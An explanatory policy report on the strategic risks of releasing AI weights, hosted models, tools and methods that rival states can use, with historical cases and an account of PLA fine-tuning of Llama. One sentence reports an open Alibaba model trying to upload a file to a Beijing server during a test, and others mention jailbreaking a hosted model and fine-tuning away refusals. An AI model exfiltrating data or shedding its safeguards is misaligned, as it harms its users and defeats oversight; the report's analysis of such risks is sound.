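# Strategic Risks of Releasing AI Models and Tools That Rival States Can Use

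## What is released and how a rival state can use it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) release their work by selling access to models through apps, publishing models for download, sharing software and writing papers. Foreign governments can get most of this as easily as customers and colleagues can. A rival state is one that competes with the developer's own country for military, economic or intelligence advantage, so the United States is a rival to a Chinese developer just as China is to an American one. How much a rival gains from a release depends on what it receives and how much control the developer keeps.

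### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by running the input through a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it on huge quantities of text and adjusting the weights until the outputs come close to the ones the developer wants. Most of the cost of a model goes into training, and the result is a file that anyone can copy. Amazon's Ergo model, launched on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). At one byte each, they take up about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, though running the model takes far more expensive equipment.

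Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on new data to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, and an army might use field manuals. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that fine-tuning takes much less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. These lower requirements also let a hostile user train a model to stop refusing harmful requests and then pass the altered version on.

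Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The distiller sends the stronger model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This does not require the stronger model's weights. Developers routinely distil their own models, but the practice is contentious when the stronger model's owner has not agreed to it.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The press often calls such models "open source", which overstates what the developer has shared. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data, which most "open" releases leave out. This omission matters less to a rival state than to a scientist, because a ministry can use or adapt a model with the weights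 alone.

### Four forms of release

| Form | What the recipient holds | What the releaser can still see | What the releaser can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted app or programming interface (API) | The answers it has received | Prompts, answers, volume of use, account details | Access, for one account or for everyone |
| Downloadable weights | A complete working copy of the model | Little beyond download counts | Later versions |
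| Code and tools | A working copy of the software | Whatever users choose to report | Updates and maintenance |
| Published methods | Knowledge of how to do something | Follow-up work that others publish | Nothing |

With hosted access the model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can refuse a request, close an account or shut down the whole service. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and by the next day Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the company understood officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or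 get round its safeguards with crafted prompts. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). This is good evidence that a provider can withdraw hosted access within a day. It also suggests that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, which is a weakness if the aim is to shut out only one rival. A shutdown also cannot remove answers that users have already saved.

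A developer that publishes a model's weights loses nearly all control over them. It can take the file off Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but people who already have it can pass it on. NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive takedown requests. Users run the weights on their own machines or on rented ones, so the developer can't see their prompts. If the developer later finds a serious flaw, users can keep the old version, as the law professor Chinmayi Sharma observes in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026).

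Licences and model size both limit how a rival state can use open weights, though neither by much. Most open weights come with a licence, and some licences forbid particular uses. Ergo, for example, is free but subject to Amazon's acceptable use policy. These terms do little to stop a foreign army, which does not fear a lawsuit. Size is a slightly greater limit because the largest models usually need commercial data centres, and a government can put pressure on the companies that run them. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to see how the model is used, but the company that runs it often gains that ability. Amazon's cloud service offers models from the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, as Anews notes, and Amazon operates the servers.

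Code and tools are much like weights in that whoever downloads them keeps them. After that, the releaser can only withhold later versions. This can limit a rival's use of software that becomes outdated without maintenance, but it does almost nothing to limit the use of a finished tool that does one job.

Once a developer publishes its methods, it cannot control who uses them. The Chinese company DeepSeek described in public technical reports how it trained its V3 model at low cost. The model activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at each step, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a compact eight-bit number format. Grogan (2026) notes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, an otherwise polemical preprint, that any research team can copy these choices. He adds that several of the techniques came from American researchers. DeepSeek improved them and published the results,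 so the ideas have passed between rivals in both directions.

Developers also mix these forms. They can give vetted researchers the weights and the public only an app, or widen access in stages so that problems show up while few people have the model. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations that use it in defensive security work.

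### What a rival can do with a release

A rival can use a released model or tool in its own armed forces or intelligence services. Downloadable weights suit this best, because an intelligence analyst who types secret material into a foreign company's app gives that company the material. Grogan argues that a government holding the weights controls the capability on its own terms, since no vendor can take it away. He is writing about the US government, but the same reasoning applies to China or Russia. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models despite a licence that forbade it. Besides the weights, the user also needs computing power, suitable data, skilled people and, for many military purposes, equipment to connect the model to.

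Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that open release is the main way a rival state would acquire dangerous AI. He writes in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives directly to its army and security service. If he is right, a country that scrutinises only its own releases will miss much of the danger. Releases may still be harmful, but a reviewer should ask what the rival could build without them.

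A second use is to build something better by learning from a release. This can mean copying a published method, or starting from another developer's weights to skip the most expensive stage of training. American firms do this with Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built a proprietary coding model on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a commentary on a congressional report.

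Even when the releaser offers only hosted access, a rival can extract some of the model's abilities by distilling its answers. In his statement, Amodei argues that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, so a country short of advanced chips can build better models than its chips would otherwise allow. He does not think it lets the distiller catch up fully. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models in July 2026. Moonshot denied it, and GZERO Media reports that several AI researchers questioned whether the accusation was technically plausible. Anthropic, Amodei's company, sells the kind of access that distillers exploit, so it has a commercial as well as a security interest in the matter. Amazon, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and many smaller firms signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reflects the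 opposite interest. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique and want the law to target only unlawful extraction.

Finally, a rival can use a release against whoever published it, most obviously in a cyberattack. Hackers like open models because they can run them privately and change their settings. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. This shows that criminals or spies find an open model useful, but not that a state used it against China, where DeepSeek is based.

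Whether wide release helps attackers or defenders more is one of the main disagreements in the field. The Microsoft letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many people looking for flaws will find them sooner. Amodei thinks wide release is at least as likely to favour attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccinating a whole population takes years. Both claims can be true, since software can often be patched in days. Judging each ability separately is therefore more useful than reaching a general verdict on "openness".

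### Reversal, leak and theft

A reversal occurs when someone uses a released capability against the party that released it, whether for military purposes, espionage or competition. An army that uses a foreign model to plan operations against the country that published it has reversed the release, but an army that fine-tunes the model to schedule truck repairs has only benefited from it. Competition is the hardest case to judge, because open models are released for others to build on. Anysphere's use of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is ordinary business with a rival's product, and would become a reversal only to the extent that the resulting product displaced Moonshot's own.

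A release can also endanger the people who adopt it. In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere said that an open model from Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Such worries drive much of the American debate about Chinese models. They concern the adopter's safety, whereas a reversal harms the releaser.

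A release is also a deliberate decision. When an employee posts a model's weights without permission, that is a leak, and when an intruder copies them from a server, that is theft. The distribution channel doesn't establish which of these occurred. Mistral's BitTorrent file, for example, looked like a leak but was a release. The distinction matters because a model that a developer decides not to release can still be leaked or stolen. The Microsoft letter rightly warns that closed models can be breached. Distillation without permission doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the provider chose to offer access, but not for that purpose.

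### Who releases what in late 2026

The leading American laboratories mostly sell hosted access. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own servers, and American firms that do publish weights have often held back their most advanced models. Chinese laboratories mostly publish weights, including those of their most advanced models. In November 2026 Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) describes as the largest open model in the world. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. GZERO Media attributes this approach partly to necessity, because export controls limit Chinese firms' access to advanced chips and open release brings them outside developers who improve the models for free.

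The strongest models are American. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led public models on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Many developers still use Chinese models because they are cheap and open. In the week to 3 December, Chinese models accounted for 73% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, and American models for 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), citing CNBC. OpenRouter covers only a small part of AI use, and American apps took 81% of downloads in the third quarter.

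American and Chinese laboratories have lately moved closer together on releasing model weights. Alibaba kept the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max closed on 16 November, although it had opened earlier flagships, and promised smaller versions of the series soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Two weeks later, Amazon moved towards openness with Ergo. The two countries' laboratories still face different risks, since American ones mostly sell their models' answers and are more exposed to distillation, while Chinese ones are more exposed to people downloading their weights and using them as they like.

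### The questions a release review must answer

A release review is the assessment that a developer or government makes before it lets a model, tool or method out. It has to answer these questions, in roughly this order:

1. When others released comparable research or tools, did anyone use them against their makers, and how?
2. What have rival armed forces and intelligence services done with weights they could download?
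3. What have rivals managed to take from hosted models?
4. What would this release add to the abilities a rival can already get from substitutes, meaning other models or methods that would serve it adequately?
5. Which form of release fits that estimate: none, hosted access, early access for selected defenders, or open weights?
6. What does export-control law allow?
7. How does the rival's government judge the same risks in its own country's releases?
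8. Who will watch for use against the releaser afterwards, and what could they still do about it?

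## Learning from research and tools that were used against their makers

Anyone deciding on a release can learn more from earlier cases by recording the same facts about each one: what the makers released, why they thought it was safe, what the rival had to add (its complements, such as computers, factories and trained staff), how long the rival took, and whether anyone could have predicted the rival's use of it.

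This section covers five cases of different kinds. A Soviet radar book and an American security-testing tool were deliberately released and later used against the countries they came from. In 1940, fission physicists withheld their results. A US intelligence agency lost the EternalBlue exploit to a leak, and DeepSeek's published training method has mainly helped its competitors.

### A Soviet radar book and the American stealth aircraft

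In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, a book about how waves scatter from the edges of an object. The historian Peter Westwick explains in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021) that Ufimtsev worked at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute and had found a way to fill gaps in the existing theory of radar scattering. The US Air Force translated the book in 1971, and engineers at the American company Lockheed used it to design the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft.

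A radar finds an aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up those that bounce back. Engineers express the strength of the echo as a radar cross-section, σ, which is the area of an imaginary reflector that would return the same echo. The distance R at which a radar can detect the aircraft grows only with the fourth root of that area:

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to cut the detection distance of Soviet radars to a tenth, which required an aircraft with a radar cross-section 10,000 times smaller. Absorbent coatings could not achieve this alone, so designers also had to change the aircraft's shape, and they needed to calculate a shape's radar echo before building it.

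Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret design unit, the Skunk Works, recalls in his memoir how his mathematician Denys Overholser brought him the solution (quoted in Greenspun, *History of Stealth Aircraft*, 2016). Ufimtsev had shown how to calculate the echoes from a wing's surface and edge and combine them into an accurate total. Overholser wrote a program, Echo 1, that split an aircraft into flat panels, calculated the echo of each and added them up. He expected his first faceted design to reflect 1,000 times less than Lockheed's D-21 drone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Denys Overholser, Stealth Pioneer Whose Work Led to the F-117*.

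The Soviet authorities seem to have allowed the book's release because they saw no military value in it. "Senior Soviet designers were absolutely uninterested in my theories," Ufimtsev later said, according to The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*.

The Americans supplied a great deal themselves. By Westwick's account, the Air Force had paid for research on radar scattering since the 1950s, especially at university laboratories in Michigan and Ohio, and had built a special range to measure tiny echoes. Computers had become powerful enough to do the calculations, and they also kept the aircraft stable, since a stealthy shape often needs corrections faster than a pilot can make them. Factory workers had to make panels to unprecedented tolerances. Lockheed had to put its radar experts in charge of the design, over the objections of engineers who thought aerodynamics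 should come first. The Soviet Union had the theory but lacked much of the rest, and DARPA dates the first flight of a Russian stealth combat aircraft to 2010.

Accounts disagree about when the paper was published and when work on stealth began. Rich describes the paper as nine years old when Overholser found it, and The Moscow Times dates it to 1966, but Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 1962, which the bibliographic record supports. Rich begins the stealth story in July 1975, while the National Academies' *Richard Scherrer*, a tribute to the Lockheed project manager, dates the start of design work to that February. With either start date, about 13 years passed between publication and use. The F-117 first flew in 1981 and saw large-scale combat in January 1991, over Baghdad. It never attacked the Soviet Union, but it reduced the value of the air defences on which Soviet planners had spent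 heavily. In the 1973 war Israel had lost 109 aircraft in 18 days, mostly to the radar-guided missiles and anti-aircraft batteries of Egypt and Syria, which the Soviet Union armed. The United States developed stealth in response to that threat.

The book's contribution is less clear than the story suggests. Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* (2026) traces modern stealth to the moment Overholser came across the translated paper. Westwick agrees that the theory was a breakthrough, but he gives particular credit for recognising it to the team at Northrop, Lockheed's competitor, which had employed its own radar theorists since the early 1960s. Sweetman, in *Technically Speaking*, traces the roots of stealth to well before the 1970s, and American engineers had already applied scattering theory to the shapes of nuclear warheads. The book probably shortened a search that was already under way,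 but nobody can now measure by how much.

A Soviet censor in 1962 could hardly have foreseen Echo 1, since the computers it needed did not exist. The general risk was easier to see, because radar was central to air defence, Ufimtsev worked for the Defence Ministry, and Soviet and American researchers read each other's journals. Ufimtsev followed American research on scattering, so Soviet science also gained from this openness.

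### What the fission physicists' silence hid and revealed

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Physicists in several countries saw that if each split released enough new neutrons, they might produce a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues abroad to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined, and in April it published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases. Within days, scientists in Germany wrote to their government about nuclear explosives.

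After the war began, American physicists did what Szilard had asked. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review fission papers, and authors agreed to delay publication. One unpublished result was Enrico Fermi's measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons. A simple reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite is cheap. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe also measured graphite and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many. German teams relied on heavy water instead, and their only large supply came from one plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers later attacked.

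American silence may have kept the Germans from discovering Bothe's error, though historians who have worked through the German records dispute this. They find that army scientists already suspected impurities in the graphite and rejected purification as too expensive. They also argue that Germany decided against a full industrial effort in 1942 because its leaders expected the war to end before a bomb could be ready. If they are right, the silence withheld a useful number from a programme that was not going to produce a bomb anyway. Industrial capacity was scarcer than scientific knowledge. Westwick notes that scientists around the world saw in 1939 that a weapon was possible, yet building one still took the United States and its allies years of vast effort.

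The halt in publication also revealed information. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for reactions to his own work on fission and found that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He correctly concluded from the journals alone that they were working in secret on a weapon, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research the previous autumn, and historians disagree about how much Flyorov's letter influenced the programme that Stalin approved later that year.

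This case is relevant to reviewers because it shows that withholding research has effects of its own, although the physicists released nothing that could be used against them. They could have foreseen Flyorov's inference, since a whole field does not stop publishing by accident. They might have hidden more by continuing to publish harmless papers on fission. The Pentagon raised the stealth programme's secrecy to the highest level in 1976, but by Westwick's account the Soviets had learned of the work from the American trade press by 1975. The CIA did not entirely mind the leaks, because articles mixed facts with guesses. Published estimates of the B-2 bomber's radar cross-section, for example, ranged from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre.

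### Cobalt Strike and the limits of a licence

Cobalt Strike is a commercial American program for testing the security of computer networks. An organisation hires testers to attack it as a real intruder would, and the testers use the software to control the machines they break into. Its main component, Beacon, runs on a compromised computer, receiving commands and sending back data in a way designed to look like normal traffic.

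Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing network defences, went on sale in 2012. Its vendor sold licences, checked buyers and could refuse a sale, but attackers obtained copies anyway, mostly by disabling the licence check in stolen or leaked versions. By 2017 security researchers were finding Beacon, the tool's implant, in campaigns that they linked to governments. The intruders who entered US government agencies through tampered updates from SolarWinds, an American software company, also used it. The United States attributed that operation, discovered in December 2020, to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

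A skilled intelligence service already has hackers and servers, and the one behind the SolarWinds intrusion also made the tampered update, which was the hardest part. Cobalt Strike saved that service the work of writing one component and made the intrusion harder to trace, because criminals and legitimate testers used the same program. Such a service could have written a replacement, so the tool's release probably added more harm by helping less capable groups.

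This reversal was easy to predict, because attackers had been misusing Metasploit, an older testing framework, for years, and a program that imitates intruders well is also useful to them. Legal action came much later. In 2023 Microsoft, a health-sector security group and Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, obtained a US court order against servers running illegal copies. In 2024 police in several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, took down hundreds more. Fortra has reported a large fall in illegal copies since then, though the cracked versions still work and attackers can switch to other tools.

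### EternalBlue, which leaked

EternalBlue was code that exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files between computers. It let an intruder run code on a machine without the user doing anything, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept it secret for its own use. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned the company. In April, a group that called itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

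In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue, a hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency. According to the US and British governments, North Korean hackers used it four weeks later, in May, in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted British hospitals. In June, about ten weeks after the leak, Russian military intelligence used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide and cost the American drug company Merck hundreds of millions of dollars.

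EternalBlue shows what can happen once a working tool is out. Attackers needed only weeks to use it, and many organisations had still not installed the patch when WannaCry struck two months after the patch came out. The case also shows a risk of withholding, because the NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret left Windows users exposed, including Americans, and the secret still leaked. Since the NSA did not choose to release the tool, the case offers little evidence of how well developers judge the risks of a release, or how often released tools are used against their makers. A deliberate releaser can warn defenders, choose the date and leave out the dangerous part, while the NSA could only warn defenders, and in a hurry.

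### DeepSeek's recipe for reasoning models

In January 2025 DeepSeek published its R1 model and a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. The researchers gave an existing model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and adjusting the model's weights to make similar responses more likely. Over many rounds the model learned to write out long chains of reasoning before it answered. The paper also described approaches that had failed, which saved other teams the expense of trying them.

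American groups adopted the method within days. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced its central effect on a number puzzle, using small models and about $30 of computing time. Hugging Face began an open project to rebuild the parts that DeepSeek had left out. The other resources they needed were already available: rented chips, engineers who knew the field, and open base models, some of which came from Alibaba.

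The leading American companies gained less. OpenAI already had an equivalent in o1, a reasoning model it had released four months earlier without publishing its training method. The main beneficiaries were universities and smaller firms that had no equivalent.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that keeping methods closed gives only a temporary advantage, and he expected openness to attract talent. He plainly foresaw the copying and accepted it. DeepSeek also benefited from the release. *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Third Way, notes that DeepSeek's models wiped more than a trillion dollars off the value of American technology companies. Reuse of the method hurt DeepSeek only where an American product built on it took business from the company, and nobody has shown how often that happened.

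### Testing the cases against Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would protect against misuse. They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without publication (counterfactual possession) and whether attackers can understand and apply it. They ask similar questions about defenders, and also how many more people will look for a protective measure once the research is public, whether an effective measure is possible, and how hard it is to spread that measure to everyone who needs it.

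A release helps a rival most when the rival is strong enough to apply the work but has not yet done it itself. The United States was in that position with Ufimtsev's book in the early 1970s. A very capable rival can use almost any release but would probably have made the discovery already, while a weak rival cannot use it.

| Case | Would the rival have got there anyway? | Could the rival use it? | Could the other side protect itself? |
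|---|---|---|---|
| Ufimtsev's book | Probably, but later | Yes, once it had the computers | Only by rebuilding its air defences |
| Fission results (withheld) | Largely; German teams ran similar experiments | In the laboratory, but not at industrial scale | No defence against a bomb existed |
| Cobalt Strike | Yes, for state services | Yes, almost at once | Partly, through detection and takedowns |
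| EternalBlue (leaked) | Uncertain | Yes, within weeks | Yes, with a patch that many had not installed |
| R1's training method | Leading firms already had it | Yes, within days | Little to protect against except competition |

The cases only partly fit the expectation that rivals take years to use ideas against their makers and weeks to use finished tools, because American researchers applied R1's published method faster than North Korea used a working exploit. The better predictor is how much the rival already has of what else it needs, such as computers or a translation. Berkeley's researchers had everything they needed on the day the method was published, but in 1962 Lockheed did not have the computers and the Air Force had not translated the book.

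A rival may also acquire the other resources it needs to use a piece of work after its release, when the maker can no longer take it back. For example, a developer that publishes a training method because its rivals are short of chips is relying on the shortage to last. A reviewer should therefore ask what a rival lacks today and when it is likely to have it.

The cases differ more in how easily the targets could protect themselves than in what the attackers could do. Windows users could install a patch in minutes, while the Soviet Union would have had to replace much of its radar network. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed their ideas about publication from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders because vendors can fix it. They argue that AI researchers cannot assume the same of their own work. Cobalt Strike and EternalBlue both come from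 computer security, so a reviewer who relies on them when judging an AI release will tend to overestimate the chance of a fix.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, restates some of these factors as quantities. He treats the time an actor needs to find an adequate substitute as random, with a constant rate λ per year, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. If a release gives the actor a capability worth q, then the amount it has added by time t is

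q × e^(−λt)

The factor e^(−λt) is the chance that the actor would still have no substitute at time t. Commey uses illustrative rates (λ) of 0.95 for a well-resourced adversary and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. If the capability is equally useful to both, one year after release it adds about 39% of its full value for the adversary and 50% for the defenders. He did not measure these rates, but a reviewer can use the formula to see what to estimate. OpenAI in effect already had a substitute for R1's method when DeepSeek published it, so the release added little for OpenAI but nearly its full value for a university laboratory.

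Shevlane and Dafoe's framework fits rival states imperfectly because it leaves out military instability. It considers attackers who misuse research and defenders who protect people from that misuse. But an air force that builds stealth aircraft may upset the balance between two nuclear powers even if it never attacks anyone. According to Westwick, Soviet theorists saw before the Americans did that stealth and precision weapons could change how wars were fought. A reviewer of a militarily useful release therefore has to ask, separately from misuse, whether it would make one side feel less secure.

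### How reasoning from precedents goes wrong

People remember the releases that were used against their makers. The US Air Force had a programme for translating Soviet technical literature, but people rarely write about the translations that proved useless. Suppose a reviewer knows of two clear cases of a release being used against its makers, such as Ufimtsev's book and Cobalt Strike. The rate would be one in ten if they came from 20 comparable releases, but one in 10,000 if they came from 20,000. The reviewer can't tell from the two cases alone which rate is closer to the truth.

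Borrowed ideas that fail are also forgotten. Westwick mentions that the X-ray laser, the centrepiece of President Reagan's missile-defence plan, drew key concepts from a Soviet conference that an American weapons physicist attended. The laser never became a working weapon, and people rarely cite the conference as a warning about openness, though Soviet science reached an American military project in much the same way as in the stealth case.

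Secrecy causes the opposite error by hiding cases in which research was used against its makers. The Pentagon did not admit that the stealth programme existed until 1980 or that the F-117 existed until 1988, and Lockheed credited Ufimtsev publicly only in the early 1990s. For most of three decades his book looked like a harmless release. An AI model that a foreign intelligence service uses well today may look equally harmless, so a short list of known misuse is weak evidence of safety. Third Way made this mistake in January 2025 when it reassured readers that reports of abuse of Meta's open Llama models could be counted on one hand, even though Chinese military researchers had already adapted a Llama model.

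People who tell these stories exaggerate what the release contributed, because the many other things needed to use it are dull. Rich called Ufimtsev's paper the "Rosetta Stone" of stealth, and a single translated paper is more interesting to read about than 20 years of Air Force research contracts.

Advocates of openness choose their precedents too. Third Way's main examples are encryption and Android, the phone operating system that Google released as open source. In 1977 the US government published an encryption standard for public use, and Third Way argues that public algorithms are the safest because experts everywhere have tried to break them. It credits Android's openness with putting an American-made operating system on almost every smartphone. Both examples help balance the stealth story, though Third Way cautions that AI need not follow Android's path. It also notes that the Chinese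 company Huawei built its own closed system, HarmonyOS, on Android, so Android could equally be cited as a tool used against its makers.

Precedents can also mislead because the technologies differ. Kelly Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, said that the Soviets could not have copied Lockheed's SR-71 spy plane even from its blueprints, because they could not work titanium the way Lockheed did. Downloading a model's weights is closer to getting the aircraft than the blueprints. Westwick also points out that stealth had no commercial uses, whereas AI has many. Private companies in a rival country will therefore build up computing power and trained staff for their own reasons, and the army can draw on them.

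A reviewer can correct for some of this by choosing the cases before knowing how they turned out. For example, the reviewer could list every model above a certain size that one country's laboratories published in a given year, then trace the uses of each. Where none is found, the reviewer should record "no known use" with the date and check again later. In 1974, a reviewer would have recorded "no known use" for Ufimtsev's book, and outsiders would have had no reason to change that entry during the 1980s, while the F-117 was flying in secret.

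## Tracing what rivals do with downloaded model weights

Developers cannot see how people use weights they have downloaded, so anyone studying what a rival's armed forces have done with a model must rely on what those forces and their suppliers publish. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the firms that work with it publish a lot, including journal articles, patent applications, tenders and contract awards. Each type of document supports a narrower conclusion than headline writers tend to draw.

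| Document | What a reader can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Named people had the model and tried it on a task | Whether any military unit wanted the result |
| Patent application | An institution thought the method worth claiming | Whether anyone built it, and with which of the models it lists |
| Tender | A unit wanted to buy something | Whether anyone supplied it |
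| Contract award | A company won the work | Whether the product arrived and worked |
| User's own announcement | Staff have the system | How much they use it, and how well it performs |

Finding the original document helps because press accounts often get the model's name wrong. The reader can then check who wrote the document, which weights they started from, and whether any later document suggests that anyone bought or used the resulting model.

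### ChatBIT

In June 2024, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology published a paper by six Chinese researchers about a model called ChatBIT. Three worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University of China, and two at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. A Beijing city science fund supported the work.

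Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, wanted a model that could help analysts with open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news sites. They wrote that ordinary language models invent too many facts for this work. To make their model, ChatBIT, they fine-tuned Llama 13B, a model with 13 billion weights from the American company Meta, on about 100,000 military dialogue records they had collected online. They then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that a mostly American university team had also built from Llama. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on a measure called BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of another, ROUGE.

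Both measures compare the wording of a model's answer with a reference answer. In its basic form, ROUGE-1 is

(words the two answers share) / (words in the reference answer)

while BLEU is roughly the share of the model's own words and phrases that also appear in the reference. Neither measures truth: "the laboratory develops drones" and "the laboratory no longer develops drones" overlap almost completely. A model fine-tuned on military dialogues also picks up their phrasing, which can raise its score even if it has learned no new facts. A gain of two or three points, on what is normally a 100-point scale, is modest.

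Some news reports overstated ChatBIT's performance, including Tom's Hardware, which said it reached around 90% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) makes clear that this figure is for another model, Vicuna. It is inaccurate even for Vicuna, whose developers claimed about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, a weaker model than GPT-4, and used GPT-4 only as the judge.

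Reports also disagree about which Llama the team used. Pomfret and Pang (2024), whose Reuters story brought the paper to wide attention, call it Llama 2 13B and date it to February 2023, but Meta did not publish Llama 2 until that July. The researchers' abstract names "LLaMA-13B", which fits the first Llama. Meta offered that model only to researchers who applied for it, and someone posted the files publicly about a week later. The ChatBIT team may therefore have used a leaked copy, which would make the case weaker evidence about deliberate release than most commentators have assumed, though it would still be evidence of what military researchers do with weights once they have them.

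Nobody has shown that ChatBIT went beyond research. Its makers did not state whether any unit had put it into service, and they described strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore later. Cheung reports that they considered it ready for military question-answering, but developers tend to rate their own systems favorably. In one of their examples, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, but an analyst could have found the same information on the laboratory's website.

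Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) on which developers train most models. The comparison is unfair because ChatBIT inherited its general ability from Llama and needed only fine-tuning. Vicuna's makers used even less data, about 70,000 conversations. A better reason for doubt is that the team gathered its records online, so the model probably learned little that an analyst could not find with a search engine.

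### A licence that bound only one side

Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It also dismissed the version involved as outdated, according to Tom's Hardware. The policy prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but Meta had few ways to enforce this, as Pomfret and Pang point out. Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers" and wants stronger oversight. Members of Congress had already proposed one form of oversight, the ENFORCE Act, which would extend export controls to AI models.

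In practice the ban restrained the American armed forces more than the Chinese ones, because Meta could sue an American contractor. On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American national-security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Fortune (2024) contrasted the announcement with the licence's ban on military applications. Meta soon made the same exception for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and in September 2025 for NATO, EU institutions and several European and Asian allies. The ChatBIT story probably did not prompt the change, because arranging government partnerships takes longer than three days. The new policy removed a restriction on the American side but did not change the PLA's position.

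### What the PLA has done since

Other Chinese military researchers were experimenting with Llama in 2024. Cheung found that engineers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, had used Llama 2 to teach a simulated aircraft to jam enemy radar. Llama set the broad parameters of the jamming, and a smaller program that learned by trial and error made the rapid adjustments. The combination raised the simulation's reward score, a measure of how well the jamming worked, by 25–31%. Researchers at the state weapons maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in exercises. Both projects relate more directly to combat than ChatBIT does, but they ran only in simulation.

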